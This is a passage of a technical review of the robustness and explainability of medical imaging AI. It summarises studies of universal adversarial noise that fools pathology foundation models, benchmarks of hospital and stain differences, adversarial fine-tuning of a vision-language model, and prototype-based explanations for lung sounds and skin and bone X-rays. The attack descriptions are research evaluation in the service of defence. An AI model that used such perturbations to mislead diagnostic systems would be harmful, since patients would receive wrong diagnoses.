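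For each of seven models, they trained a linear classifier on the features of unaltered patches and tested it on patches from a separate set of 50 patients, with and without the pattern. With UNI2-h, accuracy fell to 12.3%, barely above the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes. They did not adjust the pattern for the other six models, yet accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath. Patterns made with the other models also lowered accuracy with models they were not made with.

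The effect was much weaker on tissue from elsewhere in the body. The same pattern reduced accuracy by about 20% across the models on patches of six tumour types from another collection. The pattern is universal in that it needs no adjustment, but how much it reduces accuracy depends heavily on the images.

Wang and colleagues also made narrower patterns, some for a single patch and some for a single tissue class. Accuracy before the change was 97.4%.

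| Pattern made for | Accuracy on the images used to make it | Accuracy on unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| One tissue class | 1.4% | 29.8% (same class) |
| All images | 14.1% | 12.3% |

The first row is weak evidence of what the model has learned in general, because a search can exploit the peculiarities of one patch. The last row is more informative, since the pattern worked as well on new patients as on the patches used to make it. But the rows aren't strictly comparable, because the two narrower searches raised the classifier's loss, while the universal one changed the features.

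As a control, Wang and colleagues added random noise within the same limit of 20. It had a negligible effect on every model, as the calculation with 150,528 numbers would predict. This shows that the structure of the pattern matters, not just its size. The control was somewhat too weak, because evenly distributed random values between −20 and 20 have a typical size of about 11.5, while many values in the optimised pattern were at the limit. Shuffling the optimised pattern's values would have been a fairer test, though it probably wouldn't have eliminated so large a difference.

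They describe the altered patches as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but do not report testing whether pathologists could tell them apart. The limit of 20 levels is about 20 times the change of 0.004 in the cancer-imaging review. The seven models may therefore be harder to fool than those earlier classifiers, although the tasks and attacks differ too much for a proper comparison.

### What the models have in common

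Wang and colleagues conclude that independently trained models share a weakness because they have converged on a similar way of representing tissue. The transfer of adversarial examples between models is good evidence that they share a weakness, but this explanation for it may be wrong.

The seven models come from only four developers, and one of them, H0-mini, is a smaller model trained to imitate another, H-optimus-0. All seven are vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of small squares before processing it. Wang and colleagues point out that the noise pattern often has a visible grid that lines up with these squares. The pattern may therefore exploit how the models divide an image, which has nothing to do with tissue. Testing it on a convolutional network, which doesn't divide images this way, would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues left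 that for later work.

For a hospital, whether two foundation models share weaknesses matters more than where those weaknesses come from. Running both models and trusting the result when they agree gives less protection if the same change to an image can mislead both.

Wang and colleagues warn that proprietary and regulated diagnostic systems could also be vulnerable. They extrapolate from seven publicly available models and from classifiers of single patches. They also expect systems that diagnose a whole slide by combining thousands of patches to fail, but they did not test one.

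### Differences between hospitals

Adversarial examples are made by searching for the worst possible change to an image, which doesn't happen in routine scanning. However, hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and foundation models pick up those differences. If one hospital supplies mostly cancers and another mostly healthy tissue, a classifier can use the staining as a shortcut.

The benchmark PathoROB measures how serious this is. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD, which developed it with the company Aignostics and other partners, says it contains about 100,000 patches from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The researchers could identify a patch's hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy from the features of 20 foundation models. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had associated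 with healthy tissue.

A model can encode the hospital and still be useful, provided that the tissue type counts for more. PathoROB's *robustness index* tests this by looking at the patches whose features are most similar to those of a given patch:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of these neighbours with the same tissue type but from another centre, and OS is the number with another tissue type but from the same centre. The index adds up the counts over all patches before dividing. Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has 11 close neighbours: seven tumour patches from A, three tumour patches from B and one healthy patch from A. The index ignores the first seven because they share both tissue type and centre, so they can't show which matters more. The other four give 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The index is 1 if all the counted neighbours share the patch's tissue type, and 0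 if they all share its centre. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) used an earlier version, the ratio of SO to OS, on which only Virchow2 scored above 1.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, calculated the index for 20 pathology models on Camelyon, a set of lymph-node patches with and without breast cancer. Virchow2 scored 0.81, UNI2-h 0.52, Prov-GigaPath 0.38 and Phikon-v2 0.02. But a patch contributes nothing to a model's score if all its neighbours match it on both counts, and only 10 to 46% of patches contributed, depending on the model. Two models' scores may therefore be based on different sets of patches.

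Grisi and colleagues propose a margin defined for every patch. It compares a patch's distance to the nearest patches of the same tissue from other centres with its distance to the nearest patches of other tissue from the same centre. By this measure, the centre outweighed the tissue type for 13% of patches even with Virchow2, and for 99% with the worst model, Hibou-L.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, take a different approach to natural variation by simulating 40 types of image change, none of which is found by searching for a model error. Twelve types, such as blur and compression, apply to any image, and 28 imitate faults of particular techniques, such as metal streaks on CT or stain variation in pathology. For each type they aim for five levels of severity, based on a measure of how similar the altered image looks to the original.

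Gemini-2.5-flash was the most accurate model at answering questions about medical images, but also the least stable. Altering the images cut its accuracy by 36 points from 67%, and MedGemma's by about 3 points. But after Cui and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma to locate findings on an image, altered images cut its accuracy from 65% to 22%. In their tests of models that outline organs and lesions, nine of the 15 most damaging changes were specific to a medical technique, so a benchmark with only generic blur and noise would have missed most of them. These tests included no pathology slides. The severity scale measures how different an image looks, not how often a hospital would produce it, and a technician might reject and retake an image at the highest level.

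### Do worst-case results predict reliability?

Adversarial testing can be defended even if no one ever attacks a hospital. If adding a faint pattern to an image makes a model's prediction wrong while a pathologist can still see the tissue clearly, the prediction depended on something a pathologist wouldn't use. A new scanner might alter the same feature by accident. The cancer-imaging review makes this argument and attributes the failures to fine statistical patterns that clinicians can't see.

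The objection is that a scanner would have to alter tens of thousands of pixel values in just the right directions to have the same effect. Random noise of similar size did almost nothing in Wang and colleagues' own control. Real changes can also be fairly harmless. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner, and found encouraging robustness, particularly after the researchers added a few slides with varied staining to the training data.

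If the defenders are right, models that resist attacks should also perform well on images from new hospitals, but the published figures give little support for this. Virchow2's robustness index on Camelyon is more than twice Prov-GigaPath's, yet Wang and colleagues' adversarial pattern damaged Virchow2 much more. Two models are too few to settle the question, and the pattern may have transferred better to Virchow2 because Virchow2 resembles UNI2-h.

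*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison, reporting both the PathoROB index and the damage from adversarial attacks for ten models. Before fine-tuning, the rank correlation between a high index and low damage is only about 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With ten models, a correlation that small can't be distinguished from no relationship. H-Optimus-0, for instance, had an above-average index of 0.81 but was damaged most by the attacks.

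It is possible to search for the worst case among realistic changes only. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, did this for twelve pathology models. Instead of moving each pixel freely, they varied the settings φ of a transformation T, such as the angle of a rotation or the strength of a stain, and looked for the settings that

maximise L(T(x; φ), y), with φ within a set distance of its normal value

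They repeated the search for a range of limits and averaged the AUC over them. The average was about 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom, 0.6 to 0.75 for changes of stain and colour, and 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, which again results from searching deliberately for changes that cause errors. The staining result is probably the most useful to a hospital, because staining varies between laboratories.

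Even this test's results differed from PathoROB's. Phikon-v2 was among the most robust models in Yajnik and colleagues' searches, although it has one of the lowest PathoROB robustness indexes. It may tolerate a change of stain in a single image but still group images by hospital, and a classifier trained on unbalanced data could then learn the hospital as a shortcut. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) brings the simulated changes closer to practice by targeting known, measurable staining conditions.

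PathoROB isn't a complete guide to reliability either. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven models on grading prostate cancer. Virchow2 was 72% accurate when the training and test patches came from the same slide, but only 47% accurate on a slide it hadn't seen, tying for last. The benchmark used only nine slides, all from one institution, so its results are more useful as a warning about differences between patients than as a ranking of models.

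The objectors therefore seem to be right about prediction. A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but not how often that weakness will affect patients. To estimate that, a developer needs slides from other hospitals. Adversarial examples are still worth using where someone could tamper with images, and for training models.

### Training on adversarial examples

*Adversarial training* puts the search inside the training loop. Instead of the ordinary average loss, it minimises

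the average, over training images, of the largest loss that any allowed change δ can cause

The program runs PGD on a batch of images, updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered versions, and repeats. It has to generate new altered images each time because changes that caused errors with the old parameters may not cause errors with the updated ones.

Joel and colleagues found that iterative adversarial training reduced the damage to their cancer classifiers, but less so against stronger attacks. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* reports similarly uneven results after five rounds of retraining. The share of retinal scans whose prediction changed fell from 70% to 13%, but skin-lesion images showed no notable improvement. For chest X-rays the share fell from 82% to 47%, but this isn't clear evidence of greater robustness, because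 the network was by then classifying most of the attacked X-rays as normal. Accuracy on unaltered images didn't change in these experiments.

The usual objection to adversarial training is that it reduces performance on unaltered images. The cancer-imaging review describes this trade-off as frequent, but *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports no significant loss of AUC on chest X-rays, given a large dataset and a change to *batch normalisation*. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network according to their average and spread in the current batch of images. Adversarial images produce values with a different average and spread, so the researchers normalised them separately from the unaltered images.

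In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures for both the benefit and the drawback. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model that takes an image and a question, on about 71,000 medical questions covering eight types of image. One version answers directly, while the other writes out its reasoning first. They used PGD to attack the images.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
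|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Ordinary | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Direct answer | Adversarial | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Reasoning first | Ordinary | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning first | Adversarial | 91.5% | 84.5% |

Adversarial fine-tuning lowered performance on unaltered images by a little under 3 percentage points. On microscope images, the closest to pathology, the drop was 3.0 points for direct answers and 5.1 for the reasoning version. The fine-tuning also took a third more computing time.

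Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. In the direct-answer version, it lowers accuracy by 2.7 points on unaltered images and raises it by 56.2 points on attacked ones. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 4.5% of images are attacked, and few hospitals are likely to face a rate close to that. This calculation counts all errors equally and leaves out any benefit for images from other scanners or hospitals, which Pramana and colleagues didn't measure.

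Ordinary fine-tuning appears to have made the model more fragile. Before any medical training, it scored 78% on unaltered images and 59.5% under attack. The whole-number scores for each image type suggest a much smaller test, perhaps 100 questions per type, but the gap between 59.5% and the fine-tuned model's 26% is too large for test size alone to explain. Cui and colleagues' result for MedGemma supports the same conclusion, though it came from simulated faults instead of attacks. A developer who adapts a general model to a medical task should test its robustness again afterwards.

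Pramana and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps a model resist attacks, because the reasoning version did 2 points better after adversarial training. But that version also went through an extra stage of adversarial training, which could explain the difference, and after ordinary fine-tuning it did slightly worse. They also tested only PGD, the attack they had trained against, so a different attack might do more damage.

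### Fine-tuning against scanners and stains

For most hospitals, domain mismatch is the more pressing problem, and it can be reduced without adversarial examples. The PathoROB researchers tried correcting the images or existing models' features. According to BIFOLD, this substantially reduced the risk of errors caused by differences between hospitals but did not eliminate it. Such corrections can also have uneven effects. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), which examines whole-slide diagnoses, a statistical correction called ComBat raised one classifier's robustness score from 66 to 74 on lymph-node slides but lowered it from 91 to 86 on breast cancer slides.

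Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned the foundation models themselves so that their features would depend less on scanner and stain. The procedure needs no diagnoses. All ten models they tested improved, and the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features for the lymph-node patches formed clusters that partly matched the five hospitals but were unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the clusters largely matched whether cancer was present and hardly matched the hospital. The fine-tuning data included none of these hospitals, so the model had not merely memorised their stains.

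All ten models also became less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, although the fine-tuning wasn't designed to protect against attacks. The average damage score fell from 35 to 26. This is the best evidence here that adversarial attacks and hospital differences affect some of the same fragile features. The overlap looks partial, because a model's gain on one measure didn't predict its gain on the other. Phikon-v2 gained the most on the PathoROB index but almost the least against attacks. Virchow2 gained little on the index, where it was already strong, but its damage score fell from 31 to 8.

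Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off with performance on unaltered images and an overall gain of 43%. That percentage is based on the models' positions in a ranking, and the underlying scores changed much less. The average over 63 whole-slide tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. When they trained linear classifiers on patch features, the average score barely changed, from 83.2 to 83.3. Six models improved on that test and four got worse. H0-mini had the largest drop, 1.1 points.

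## Lung sounds: choosing prototypes and outliers by resistance to attack

An attack may flip one prediction in a single step but need many steps to flip another. Chang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Example-based Explanations with Adversarial Attacks for Respiratory Sound Analysis*, used this difference to sort recordings of breathing. Recordings whose predictions resisted the attack became prototypes of their group, and those whose predictions flipped almost at once became criticisms. Developers usually choose both kinds of example from the data alone, so that method can serve as a baseline for judging the new one.

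### Matching a few patients to the whole dataset

The standard method, MMD-critic, comes from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. It looks for a few real patients whose spread of values matches that of the whole dataset. To compare patients it uses a *kernel*, a function k that equals 1 for two identical patients and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) then measures the mismatch between all the patients, x, and the prototypes, z:

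MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, z) + average k(z, z′)

The averages include each patient paired with itself. The first term doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many patients. The third penalises prototypes that resemble one another, which makes the method less likely to choose the same kind of patient twice.

Trying every possible set of prototypes would take too long, so MMD-critic uses a greedy search. It starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the patient who lowers MMD² the most, until it has as many as the developer asked for.

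The criticisms come from the *witness function*, which compares how crowded the data and the prototypes are around a given patient:

witness(x) = average k(x, all patients) − average k(x, prototypes)

A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent patients like this one, and a negative value means that they over-represent them. MMD-critic chooses the patients with the largest absolute values as criticisms. It also adds a diversity term, because otherwise copies of the same strange recording could fill the list. This term is the logarithm of the determinant of the table of similarities between the criticisms. For two criticisms with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², so the penalty is zero for unrelated patients (the logarithm of 1 is 0) and large for nearly identical ones.

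### A worked example with four patients

Suppose four patients have values of 2, 3, 4 and 13 on a blood test, and the kernel is exp(−d²), where d is the difference between two values. Patients one unit apart have a similarity of 0.37, those two units apart have 0.02, and the patient with 13 has practically no similarity to anyone else.

| Value | Average similarity to all four patients | MMD² as the only prototype | Witness value with 3 as the prototype |
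|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.48 | already chosen |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| 13 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

The patient with 3 gives the lowest MMD² and becomes the prototype. The patient with 13 then has by far the largest witness value and becomes the criticism, as most people would have chosen by eye.

But the result depends on two settings. The first is the number of prototypes. If the developer asks for two prototypes instead of one, the patient with 13 changes from a criticism to a prototype. The search adds this patient because doing so lowers MMD² to 0.16, while adding a patient with 2 or 4 would only lower it to 0.25.

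The other setting is the width of the kernel. With exp(−0.01d²), even the patients with 4 and 13 have a similarity of 0.44. The prototype is now 4, and the witness values are −0.15 for both 2 and 3, and 0.08 for 13. The criticism would be 3 by a narrow margin, although 3 is an ordinary value, because the single prototype overstates how many patients have values near 3. A developer who wants to find underrepresented patients should therefore check the sign of the witness value as well as its size.

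The guarantee that the greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible score depends on conditions that Jitkrittum (2017) sets out in a talk with the same title as Kim and colleagues' paper. One condition limits how similar different patients can be. The limit is 1/85 for four patients, far below the 0.37 in this example, and about one in a billion for 1,000 patients. The search may still work well when these conditions fail, but the guarantee no longer applies.

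### Adding importance weights

MMD-critic treats all its prototypes as equally important. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype a weight of zero or more. At each step, it adds the patient whose average similarity to the data is least accounted for by the current weighted prototypes, then recalculates all the weights. The method also removes the limit on the similarity between patients, but its guarantee is weaker than the 63% guarantee.

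In the example, ProtoDash first chooses 3 and gives it a weight of 0.43. That leaves 0.19 of the average similarity unexplained for 2 and 4 each, and 0.25 for 13, so it adds 13 with a weight of 0.25. The larger group's prototype gets the larger weight, but the weights aren't shares of the patients. The group around 3 contains three of the four patients, yet 3 has only 63% of the total weight because 2 and 4 are only partly similar to it.

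ProtoDash can also choose examples from one dataset to represent another. When Gurumoorthy and colleagues gave it a target set containing only one handwritten digit, almost all the examples it picked from a mixed collection showed that digit. A developer could use the method to find the training patients who most resemble those at a new hospital.

The team's medical test used 40 health questionnaires that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had sent to thousands of people in 2013 and 2014. For each questionnaire, they chose ten prototypes and measured how well these represented each of the other 39. A public-health expert had listed the ten questionnaires he thought most important. The rankings from ProtoDash and a slower version of it matched his list more closely than those from competing methods. This is some evidence that the rankings make sense, although it comes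 from only one expert.

The prototypes that best represented the income questionnaire came from the early childhood questionnaire. Gurumoorthy and colleagues take this as a sign that early childhood affects income, and cite a study of social mobility in support. Such an effect is plausible, but ProtoDash measures only how well one set of answers represents another. It would give the same result if a third factor, such as the parents' wealth, explained both sets of answers.

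### Do criticisms help people understand the data?

Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic in a pilot study. Participants saw six groups of animal photographs, such as different kinds of fox, and assigned a new photograph to one of them. They were right 87.5% of the time when prototypes and criticisms represented the groups, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with random photographs. There were only four participants, as Jitkrittum also points out in the talk, so the difference between the first two figures could easily be luck.

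One reviewer for the 2016 NIPS conference, the machine-learning meeting that published the paper, wrote that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Another noted that the method for finding criticisms looks like outlier detection, but the paper didn't compare it with any existing outlier detector. Both objections seem right. The pilot study suggests that well-chosen examples are better than random ones, but not that the witness function is the best way to find unusual cases.

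### Using the model's own boundary

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, also objected that MMD-critic takes little account of how the classifier separates the classes, even when the method runs on features from inside the network. They proposed choosing examples with an iterated version of the FGSM attack described in the pathology case. Images that the model still classified correctly after ten steps became prototypes, and images that it misclassified after one step became criticisms.

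Stock and Cisse tested the idea on crowd workers, who assigned a photograph to one of six classes after seeing six examples of each. Workers were right 57.1% of the time when the attack chose the prototypes and criticisms, 50.6% when MMD-critic chose them, and 49.8% when the images were random. Stock and Cisse conclude that the attack chooses better examples. But each figure has an uncertainty of about 3 points, and a gap as large as the one between the attack and MMD-critic would arise by chance about one time in six. They also write that adding criticisms always helped, but in their results it helped only with the attack. With MMD-critic, accuracy fell from 53.2% to 50.6% when criticisms replaced half of the prototypes.

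Stock and Cisse's more convincing result concerns a bias in the model. Among the training photographs of basketball, 53% showed at least one black person and 55% at least one white person. Among the prototypes they inspected, the figures were 78% and 44%. Among the criticisms, they were about 20% and 90%. This suggested that the model was using skin colour to recognise basketball. To test this, they found pairs of similar photographs on the internet that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people. The model labelled every photograph with a black person as basketball and gave the others different labels.

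### Sorting 6,898 breaths

Chang and colleagues applied the same method to lung sounds. A doctor listening through a stethoscope may hear *crackles*, which are short and explosive, or *wheezes*, which last longer. The team used a public database of 920 recordings from 126 people, made with one microphone and three kinds of stethoscope at seven places on the chest. It contains 6,898 labelled breathing cycles.

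| Label | Cycles | Used to train the model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3,642 | 1,513 |
| Crackle | 1,864 | 616 |
| Wheeze | 886 | 281 |
| Crackle and wheeze | 506 | 131 |

They filtered out some noise, made every cycle four seconds long and converted each one into a *spectrogram*, an image of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Image networks then classified the spectrograms. Some versions included *dilation*, which lets a network cover a wider stretch of sound at once, and *attention*, which learns how much weight to give each moment and frequency.

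The researchers report two overall measures. The *average score* is the mean of sensitivity (how well the model recognises abnormal cycles) and specificity (how well it recognises normal ones). The *unweighted average recall* is the share of cycles the model classifies correctly in each of the four classes, averaged over the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Network | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average score | Unweighted average recall |
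|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer network with dilation | 35.9% | 69.9% | 52.89% | 40.26% |
| ResNet with dilation and attention | 51.8% | 50.2% | 51.02% | 46.82% |

Both networks beat the earlier methods in the team's comparison, including a network that learned prototypes during training, which had an average score of 50.37% and a recall of 36.16%. However, the best network's average score is less than 3 points above the 50% that a program would get by always answering "normal", with a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. The ResNet's recall of 46.82% is better evidence that it learned something, because guessing would give 25%, but it still misclassified about half of the normal breaths.

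These results also don't measure the value of the examples. The networks' scores come from their design and training, and the team selected the prototypes and criticisms afterwards, using the ResNet with dilation and attention.

### What the selected sounds looked like

When the researchers allowed the attack more steps, fewer recordings withstood it and became prototypes. When they made a single step smaller, fewer recordings changed predicted class and became criticisms. So both categories depend on the settings, as they do with MMD-critic.

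Chang and colleagues show one prototype and one criticism for each class. The normal prototype is regular breathing, the crackle prototype has the short bursts that medical descriptions mention, and the wheeze prototype has a longer sound. For the class with both crackles and wheezes, they could see only that the prototype differed from normal breathing. In the normal, crackle and wheeze criticisms, the typical sound fills only part of the recording. They think this is why a single attack step was enough to change the model's prediction.

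Chang and colleagues used the attention weights to mark the parts of each spectrogram that mattered most to the network. For the crackle prototype, the marked region included the part without breathing. They suggest that the breath was too short, but the network may have learned a shortcut, such as the background noise of a particular stethoscope. They could have tested this by removing the breath from the recording and checking whether the network still predicted a crackle. They could also have counted the devices among all the prototypes and criticisms, as Stock and Cisse counted people in the basketball photographs, since eight spectrograms are too few to reveal such a pattern.

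The researchers write that their examples can help physicians explore extreme cases and make informed decisions, but they report no test of this. They relied on their own comparison of the spectrograms with published descriptions of lung sounds, and no clinician judged whether the prototypes were typical or the criticisms unusual. They also didn't change the model in response to the examples, so the study can't show that the method makes a model more robust. This lack of evaluation is common in the field. Markus and colleagues found that researchers still had no established quantitative measures for judging example-based explanations.

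### Does resistance to attack mean that a case is typical?

Chang and colleagues assume that prototypes lie near the centre of their class, which makes them hard to attack, and that outliers are easy to attack. The four blood-test patients show that this assumption can fail. Suppose they all have a disease, and a classifier predicts it for any value above 1.5. If each step of an attack lowers the value by 1, the prediction flips after one, two and three steps for the patients with 2, 3 and 4, and after 12 steps for the patient with 13. With a limit of ten steps, the patient with 13 is the only prototype, and the patient with 2, whose prediction flips first, becomes a criticism. MMD-critic instead made the patient with 3 the prototype and the one with 13 the criticism.

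A very loud wheeze might likewise lie far from the decision boundary and resist the attack, even if few people wheeze so loudly.

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, tested how often the assumption holds, though not on medical data. They ranked images of digits, clothes and everyday objects by five measures of how typical they are:

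- the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction;
- how little the prediction changes when the model trains further on other data;
- how closely many different models agree on the image;
- how confident those models are;
- whether a model can still learn the image when its training limits the effect of each example and adds noise, so that it can't memorise rare cases.

The five rankings were strongly correlated, and human judgements broadly supported them. About 400 people looked at sets of nine images from one class and picked either the best or the worst example. When they picked the worst digit, 25% of their choices came from the tenth of the images easiest to attack, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Resistance to attack is a reasonable rough guide to how typical an image is.

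The exceptions matter more for finding weaknesses. The models classified ordinary handwritten 1s with high confidence, but these were also easy to flip, presumably because a small change can turn a single stroke into part of another digit. Choosing examples by resistance to attack would therefore make many of them criticisms. The 1s with serifs, the small strokes at the top and bottom, were in the more typical half by the other measures, including distance from the boundary, but training that prevents memorisation showed that they were rare. Carlini and colleagues call such a group an *uncommon submode*. A hospital would particularly want to find groups like this, but could mistake them for typical examples if it relied on an attack alone.

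Carlini and colleagues consider counting steps generally less accurate than their own method, which measures the size of the smallest change they could find but takes 10 to 100 times as long.

The human study also shows why prototypes are hard to validate. When 50 people saw the same nine images, 80% agreed on the worst but only 27% on the best. Clinicians might likewise agree that a recording is strange but disagree about which of several ordinary wheezes is most typical. So a test of Chang and colleagues' examples could begin with the criticisms.

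### Reading an error on a prototype or a criticism

A developer can't use prototypes chosen by attack to look for the model's errors, because a recording qualifies only if the model classifies it correctly. Methods that choose prototypes without the model avoid this problem, and they are the most common kind according to Poché and colleagues. Prototypes chosen by attack still show what the model treats as a clear case, as the basketball photographs did.

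An error on a prototype from MMD-critic suggests a fault that affects many patients. If the model classifies a prototypical wheeze as normal, the developer should first ask a doctor to check the label, then run the model on the 50 most similar wheezes. If it gets 40 of them wrong, the fault is common, and the cause may lie in the training or in the way the software prepares the recordings. If it gets only two or three wrong, the prototype probably lies close to the boundary, like the ordinary 1s. A single error is also more informative when the model is good than when it is poor. The lung-sound network got more than half of the cycles wrong in an average class, so errors on many prototypes would not be surprising.

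An error on a criticism suggests that the training data include too few patients of some rare kind. In the lung-sound data, these are most likely patients with both crackles and wheezes, who supplied only 131 of the 2,541 training cycles. The developer should look for more patients like the one in the criticism, though this would do little to correct errors on a common kind of wheeze.

Some criticisms don't represent any group of patients, though. Most files in the lung-sound database contain confounding noise, such as speech or someone handling the stethoscope, so a criticism may just be a bad recording. Carlini and colleagues offer a way to separate these cases by distinguishing uncommon submodes from *memorised exceptions*, which lie close to the decision boundary and which models classify confidently unless training prevents memorisation. Many of these exceptions were ambiguous or mislabelled.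 Carlini and colleagues suggest giving less weight to errors on them and collecting more data for the uncommon submodes.

The developer can't tell how many patients an error affects from whether a patient is called a "prototype" or a "criticism", because the patient with 13 changed from one to the other when the developer asked for a second prototype. Counting the similar patients in the dataset gives a better estimate. If there are only one or two, the condition may be rare, or the hospital that supplied the data may seldom have seen it.

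## Skin cancer and fracture images: prototypes that expose shortcuts

In the lung-sound study, the researchers chose prototypes after training, so the prototypes did not affect the model's predictions. A *prototype network*, by contrast, calculates its predictions from prototypes. Each one usually represents part of an image, such as the edge of a skin lesion, rather than a whole patient. If a prototype shows something medically irrelevant to the diagnosis, a developer can switch it off without retraining the model.

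### How ProtoPNet compares patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional network divides each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and turns every patch into a vector of a few hundred numbers. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. ProtoPNet measures the distance d between the prototype and each patch, then converts it into a similarity:

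similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype, multiplies these similarities by weights, and adds the results to get a score for each species.

In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the bird's head had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype from its own species and 1.447 to one from Brewer's sparrow. If ε is negligible, the squared distances to the two prototypes were about 0.02 and 0.31. Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others. With those weights, the two prototypes together add 3.23 to the score for clay-coloured sparrow and subtract 0.53 from the score for Brewer's sparrow.

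Training has three stages. First, the program adjusts the network and the prototypes together so that each image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class and no patch close to a prototype of another class. Then it replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training patch from the same class, so the developer can show the prototype as a real picture. Finally, it adjusts the weights.

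### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

ProtoPNet encourages images of the same class to share prototypes, even when the images look different. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem this can cause with clip-art pictures sorted by whether they contain a sun or a dog. A network could learn a single prototype for both, and nobody could say what it represented.

Their alternative, PIP-Net, first learns prototypes without the labels. The program makes two altered copies of each image, which a person would still consider similar, and trains the network to assign matching patches in the two copies to the same prototype. A second term in the loss makes every prototype appear at least once in each batch of images, because the network could otherwise assign every patch to the same prototype. The network is then trained on the labels.

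PIP-Net gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1, based on its best match anywhere in the image. The score for a class is the sum of the presence scores multiplied by their weights. No weight is negative, and training pushes most of them to zero. Suppose PIP-Net finds three prototypes in a photograph of a skin lesion:

| Prototype | Presence | Weight for benign | Weight for malignant |
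|---|---|---|---|
| Colour chart beside the lesion | 1.0 | 5 | 0 |
| Even colouring | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Irregular edge | 0.9 | 0 | 3 |

The benign score is 6.0 and the malignant score is 2.7, so the model predicts benign. A developer who notices the colour chart can set its weight to zero. The benign score then falls to 1.0 and the prediction changes to malignant. If the chart had been the only prototype in the image, both scores would be zero and the model would abstain.

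Developers can set weights to zero in ProtoPNet too, but they have more prototypes to check. On the bird photographs, ProtoPNet used 2,000 prototypes and was 79.2% accurate. PIP-Net was 84.3% accurate with about 495 prototypes, and used only about ten of them in any one prediction. PIP-Net's prototypes were also purer. On average, 93% of a prototype's ten best-matching test patches showed the same body part, compared with 46% for ProtoPNet. Some of the gain in purity came from a newer convolutional network. With the older type that ProtoPNet used, PIP-Net's purity was 65%.

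### Four sets of medical images

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained PIP-Net on two public datasets, ISIC and MURA, and two from a Dutch hospital group, Ziekenhuisgroep Twente. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, and MURA contains X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders, labelled normal or abnormal. The hospital group's X-rays show hips and ankles with or without fractures.

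| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy | Abnormal images found | Prototypes | Prototypes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC (skin) | 19,190 | 94.1% | 67.0% | 119 | 13.8 |
| MURA (bones) | 36,808 | 82.1% | 72.0% | 75 | 7.6 |
| Hip | 7,548 | 94.0% | 94.9% | 99 | 7.4 |
| Ankle | 20,835 | 77.3% | 76.9% | 29 | 2.5 |

The skin result is weaker than its accuracy suggests. A program that always answered "benign" would be right on 88% of the test images, and PIP-Net missed a third of the malignant lesions. The paper reports a sensitivity of 97.7%, but it defines sensitivity as the share of benign images the model classified correctly, which is normally called specificity in medicine.

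Nauta and colleagues call the skin result comparable to an ordinary network's, which they quote as 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity. Whether malignant or benign counts as the positive class, the ordinary network found at least 75% of the malignant lesions. It also raised more false alarms than the prototype model, so the two models may differ mainly in their threshold for calling a lesion malignant.

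### Text, plaster casts and a wrong label

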